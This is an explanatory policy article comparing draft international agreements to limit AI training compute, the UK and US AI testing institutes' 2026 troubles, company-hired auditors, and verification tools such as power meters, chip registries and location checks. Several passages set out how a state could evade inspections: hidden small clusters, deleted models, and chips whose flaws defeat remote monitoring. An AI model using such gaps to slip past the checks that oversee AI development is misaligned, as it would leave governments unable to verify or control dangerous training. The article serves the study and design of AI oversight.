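No international agency yet checks what AI developers do with their computing power, but researchers have drafted rules for one. Britain and the United States have offices that test new AI models, and both ran into political trouble in 2026.

### Three proposed agencies

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that fears such a system would cause human extinction.

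A draft agreement from November 2025 would ban the use of more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI model and require approval for more than 10²². Some existing models exceed the proposed limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared facility open to inspectors.

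A related draft treaty on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Article III of the treaty sets out the agency's governing bodies.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a milder International AI Agency that would promote advanced AI as well as inspect it, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. It would grow in five phases out of national testing institutes and AI summits, with data centre inspections last. Belfield thinks it would probably consist of US allies without China.

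| | MIRI's draft agreement | Draft ISIA treaty | Belfield's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Not specified |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Needs consensus | Needs a majority | Trial inspections, with no voting rule |
| Appointing or recalling the director-general | Needs consensus | Needs two-thirds | Not specified |
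| Budget | The council adopts it and its members pay | All members adopt it and pay | Not specified |
| The technical staff's proposals | Either council member can veto them | A council majority must approve them | Not specified |

### When a council member is the suspect

Suppose China believes that the United States is training a banned model at a secret site. Under MIRI's draft, China can demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a challenge inspection. The council's two members, China and the United States, must both agree to the inspection, so the United States can block it. A recusal rule would not solve this problem, because China would then decide alone on its own accusation.

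China would have some protection at declared sites, because its inspectors would have to give written approval for every American training run above 10²² operations. American inspectors would have the same power in China. At an undeclared site, China would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and the draft offers the whistleblowers asylum.

If the evidence is credible, a member may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The draft treats force as a last resort but doesn't require the council to approve it in advance, even though one superpower would need the other's consent to inspect a suspected data centre. The council reviews the action afterwards, when the attacker can block a finding against itself.

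The ISIA treaty handles this case better because eight of the fifteen council members can approve an inspection, and the permanent members have no veto. A council member suspected of a violation may vote, but it can block the inspection only if seven other members oppose it or abstain. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter still, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

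Article X of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a suspected state another chance to obstruct an inspection, because that state must approve the inspectors. The agency keeps lists of approved people, but nothing limits how many names a state may reject. MIRI's draft has the same weakness.

Both drafts give a state 24 hours to open a suspected site and let officials search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The searches might stop someone from driving away with chips, but not from deleting a model and its training records. Both drafts limit these inspections to 20 a year in each country.

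If the ISIA council finds a violation, it can recommend sanctions. Under Article XI of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it may also take its recommendations to the UN, including the Security Council, where the United States or China could still veto the sanctions.

Belfield would make loss of access to chips the main penalty. Under a companion treaty, members could not export the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards. This would put pressure on a country that imports its chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them. US allies that make essential parts and machines could in theory cut off American companies, but they would be confronting the country that protects them.

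### An empty post or an unpaid bill

The director-general serves for four years under both MIRI's draft and the ISIA treaty, and the council may grant a second term. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can block the second term, so a director-general who wants to stay has to please both governments while supervising inspections of both. Under the ISIA treaty, six of the fifteen members could block it.

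Neither draft provides for a caretaker director-general. A vacancy would be especially damaging because only the director-general can tighten the rules in an emergency. A government that disliked a recent emergency order could prevent the next one by leaving the post empty.

The power to recall the director-general is harder to abuse. Under MIRI's draft, neither superpower could use it alone, and the ISIA proposal would require ten votes if all council members took part. But neither text requires a reason or a hearing, so a large enough group could remove a director-general the way José Bustani was removed.

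Funding is the weakest part of MIRI's draft. Only council members pay, so if the United States and China split the bill equally, either can remove half the budget by withholding its share. The other could cover the gap, but it would then be the sole funder of a body that inspects its rival. Either could also refuse to adopt a budget.

ISIA would spread the cost over all its members, using a scale based on the UN's. The council would set a maximum share, and a low maximum would make the agency less dependent on any single country. The treaty allows voluntary contributions for uses such as AI safety research and training, but doesn't list inspections as one of them. This should make it harder for a donor to pay for inspections of its rivals.

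Neither draft's governance article penalises late payment. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, published by the CTBTO, a member that falls far enough behind on its payments can lose its vote, as at the IAEA. That penalty could work at ISIA but not on a council of two, where the member that had paid would then make every decision.

Belfield's proposed agency has no funding rule. In its early phases, governments would pay for their own testing institutes, so each could cut its contribution without the others' approval.

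### The 30-day emergency power

Limits based on the number of operations go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²² after three years (10²⁴ ÷ 3³), well below the ban's threshold.

Both MIRI's draft and the ISIA treaty therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient. Under both, if waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the limits on training, the size of clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research.

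Under MIRI's draft, an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the director-general lowered the cluster limit from 16 chips to 8, the United States or China could restore the old limit on day 31 by withholding its approval. The draft also gives each of them a veto over the technical staff's decisions, but it doesn't make clear whether they could use it before the 30 days are up.

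ISIA's council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus and then decide by a majority of those present and voting, so no single government could end the emergency rule. With the minimum ten members present, six votes could keep it.

Under MIRI's draft, the expiry matters less for large training runs than for small clusters, small runs and research, because American and Chinese inspectors can still refuse to approve individual large runs. The others need no such approval.

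A short limit on emergency rules protects companies from a director-general who panics or makes a mistake, but like any expiring mandate, it rewards governments for stalling. Instead, an emergency rule could last six months unless the council votes to cancel it sooner. That would give experts time to study the danger and still prevent one official from changing the treaty permanently.

### Why give the biggest powers a veto?

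Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement would be useless without the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. They add that a small council can change the rules faster. Since neither government would trust the agency alone, each would also run its own verification. The technical staff would have to give both governments everything they learned, unfiltered.

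The argument is convincing about membership. The ISIA treaty asks the United States and China to accept inspections that eight other countries could impose, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing now. But a government can protect its interests with a veto over amendments and the budget, without also having one over inspections of its own territory. Each council member could instead have the right to demand five inspections a year without the other's consent. The draft's yearly limit already offers some protection against harassment.

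The terms are unfavorable to other countries. These countries may suggest amendments, but the council can adopt its own without their agreement. A country that leaves must first give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Members must also declare where their clusters are, and the technical staff would pass the locations to the two governments most capable of attacking the clusters. Iran raised a similar concern about the IAEA. Withholding the locations from the two governments would reduce the risk of an attack but would weaken the separate national checks on which MIRI's plan depends.

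Those checks do little for a country without its own satellites and spies. If the United States and China disagreed about a suspected site, other countries would have only two conflicting accounts to go on, without a neutral finding.

### Britain's access to new models

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. NDTV Profit describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work. But it has no legal right to see a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

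The arrangement worked well at first. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations to have seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That month, an American executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview certain new models before any other "trusted partner", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

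In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. The administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before foreign partners received them.

It is less clear how much access the institute lost. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute confirmed only that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

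The United States dropped its request in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* dates the first report of the change to 11 October. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

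The American concern was reasonable, since every additional tester is another place from which someone might steal a model. But the US government interrupted the institute's work just by asking two companies not to cooperate, without changing the institute's budget, staff or mandate.

Britain recovered its access through ministers' personal contacts and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Most countries couldn't do the same, and the institute now has a reason to avoid embarrassing the US government. An international agency would need a treaty right of access, which the developers' home countries would have to write into their own laws.

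### A new mandate for the American testers

In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce changed the purpose of its AI testing office, the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", according to CIO Dive.

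The new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The centre stayed within the standards agency NIST and became the industry's main contact for testing, according to NIST (2025).

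Focusing on demonstrable risks has some merit, because testers can more easily measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack than whether it might one day escape control. An elected government is also entitled to direct its own office. But the administration made the change without a vote in Congress, whereas no single government could rewrite the IAEA's mandate.

CAISI continued to test models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the president's AI plan, according to Claims Journal (2026). The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, announced his departure three months later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

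Burns's former job could have created a real conflict of interest when CAISI tested Anthropic's models, but excluding him from those tests would have resolved it. The news site Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. It also gave the centre little say in the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. By November CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and the centre still had no permanent head (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

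CAISI's budget was $10 million in 2026, the same as in the previous two years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would double this and give the centre a basis in law. The bill's sponsor thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

These problems also affect Belfield's plan, whose first two phases rely on a network of national institutes. If a government can replace an institute's head and keep its findings secret, an international agency that uses those findings will have the same weaknesses, so the agency would need to run some tests itself.

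### Auditors hired by the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is instead a set of voluntary commitments. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The companies hire their own auditors and presumably pay them. This gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, as it did for the factory auditors in Gujarat.

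A company that hires an auditor normally decides what the auditor examines. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls might limit that freedom, but they aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first contracts may therefore reflect what each company wants checked.

Voluntary audits could still uncover serious problems, and companies can arrange them much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. The audits would be more credible with the safeguards tested in Gujarat: central payment of auditors, random assignment and repeat checks. CAISI could do the repeat checks, though it would need more money and permission to publish the results.

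### What instruments can measure

Governments would not need to trust inspectors as much if they could check the same facts in several ways. Scher and colleagues list methods for finding out what a data centre's chips are doing, including cameras, power meters and network sensors. They also propose that the operator declare its work so that inspectors can repeat some of it on other machines.

Inspectors can detect falsified records by repeating a small sample of an operator's computing jobs. If the operator falsifies 60 jobs on a long list and inspectors repeat a random 5 percent of the list, the chance that they miss all 60 is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5 percent. An operator might leave secret work off the list instead, but power meters would then show chips using electricity when they were supposed to be idle.

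Slow cables between chips can also help, because training a model usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does. A data centre with deliberately slow connections could therefore be used to answer users' questions, but training a large model there would be difficult.

Joint inspection is useful when two governments distrust each other. American and Chinese inspectors could visit together and each install a meter on the same power line. If the two readings agreed, neither government would have to rely on the other's equipment. If they differed, the inspectors would know at once that something was wrong.

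The host might still fear that a foreign meter contained a spying device. The visitors could bring ten identical meters and let the host pick five at random to take apart. The host would then pick one of the remaining five to install. If one of the ten were rigged, the host would have a 50 percent chance of finding it and only a 10 percent chance of installing it.

Chip records would help find hidden data centres. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording every transfer from the factory to the scrapyard. At first, six companies could supply most of the information: Nvidia, the chip maker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each entry could include a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry would create a visible mismatch. Inspectors would then visit sites at random to check that the recorded chips were there.

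Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The check works only if nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another machine, and it does not show what the chip is calculating.

### What is not ready

The largest gap is in the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that built-in controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take only months. Current chips probably have flaws that would let an owner defeat remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were off.

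Small hidden sites are another problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They calculate that 16 of these chips would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days. A site that satellites might miss could therefore complete a banned training run before the council's 30-day emergency rule expired.

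Inspectors would find it even harder to judge what a finished model is being used for. The same model can help a student or design a better AI system, and inspectors can't distinguish these uses by measuring power consumption. In 2025, Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring might become impossible if models became much more capable, and models have improved a great deal since then.

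MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Governments would probably refuse to join without this exception, but it would give them a reason to classify as many sites as possible as sensitive.

The draft sensibly requires owners to switch off any group of chips if the technology isn't good enough for the technical staff to verify what the chips are doing. This gives owners a reason to cooperate, since they lose the use of their machines if they keep their work secret. But either council member can veto the staff's decisions, so the United States or China could keep its own unverified chips running.

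### The calls for an institution

Politicians have begun to ask for international oversight without settling these details. At the United Nations in September 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" and wanted its AI Security Institute to play a leading role. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". News of the American request to withhold models from that institute broke the same week.

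On 30 November, Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with independent checks on AI. A week earlier, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight.

Scientists have been clearer about the danger than about who should supervise the response. In late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. Leading AI figures warned again in September 2026 against letting models advance without safety checks. Someone would have to decide whether a scientific consensus existed, and governments could influence that decision by choosing the scientists.

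The British and UN proposals use the word "independent" but don't settle who would appoint the inspectors, whether a government could vote on an inspection of its own companies, or who would pay if a large contributor stopped. They also don't settle what the inspectors could do if the US government again asked American developers to withhold their models.
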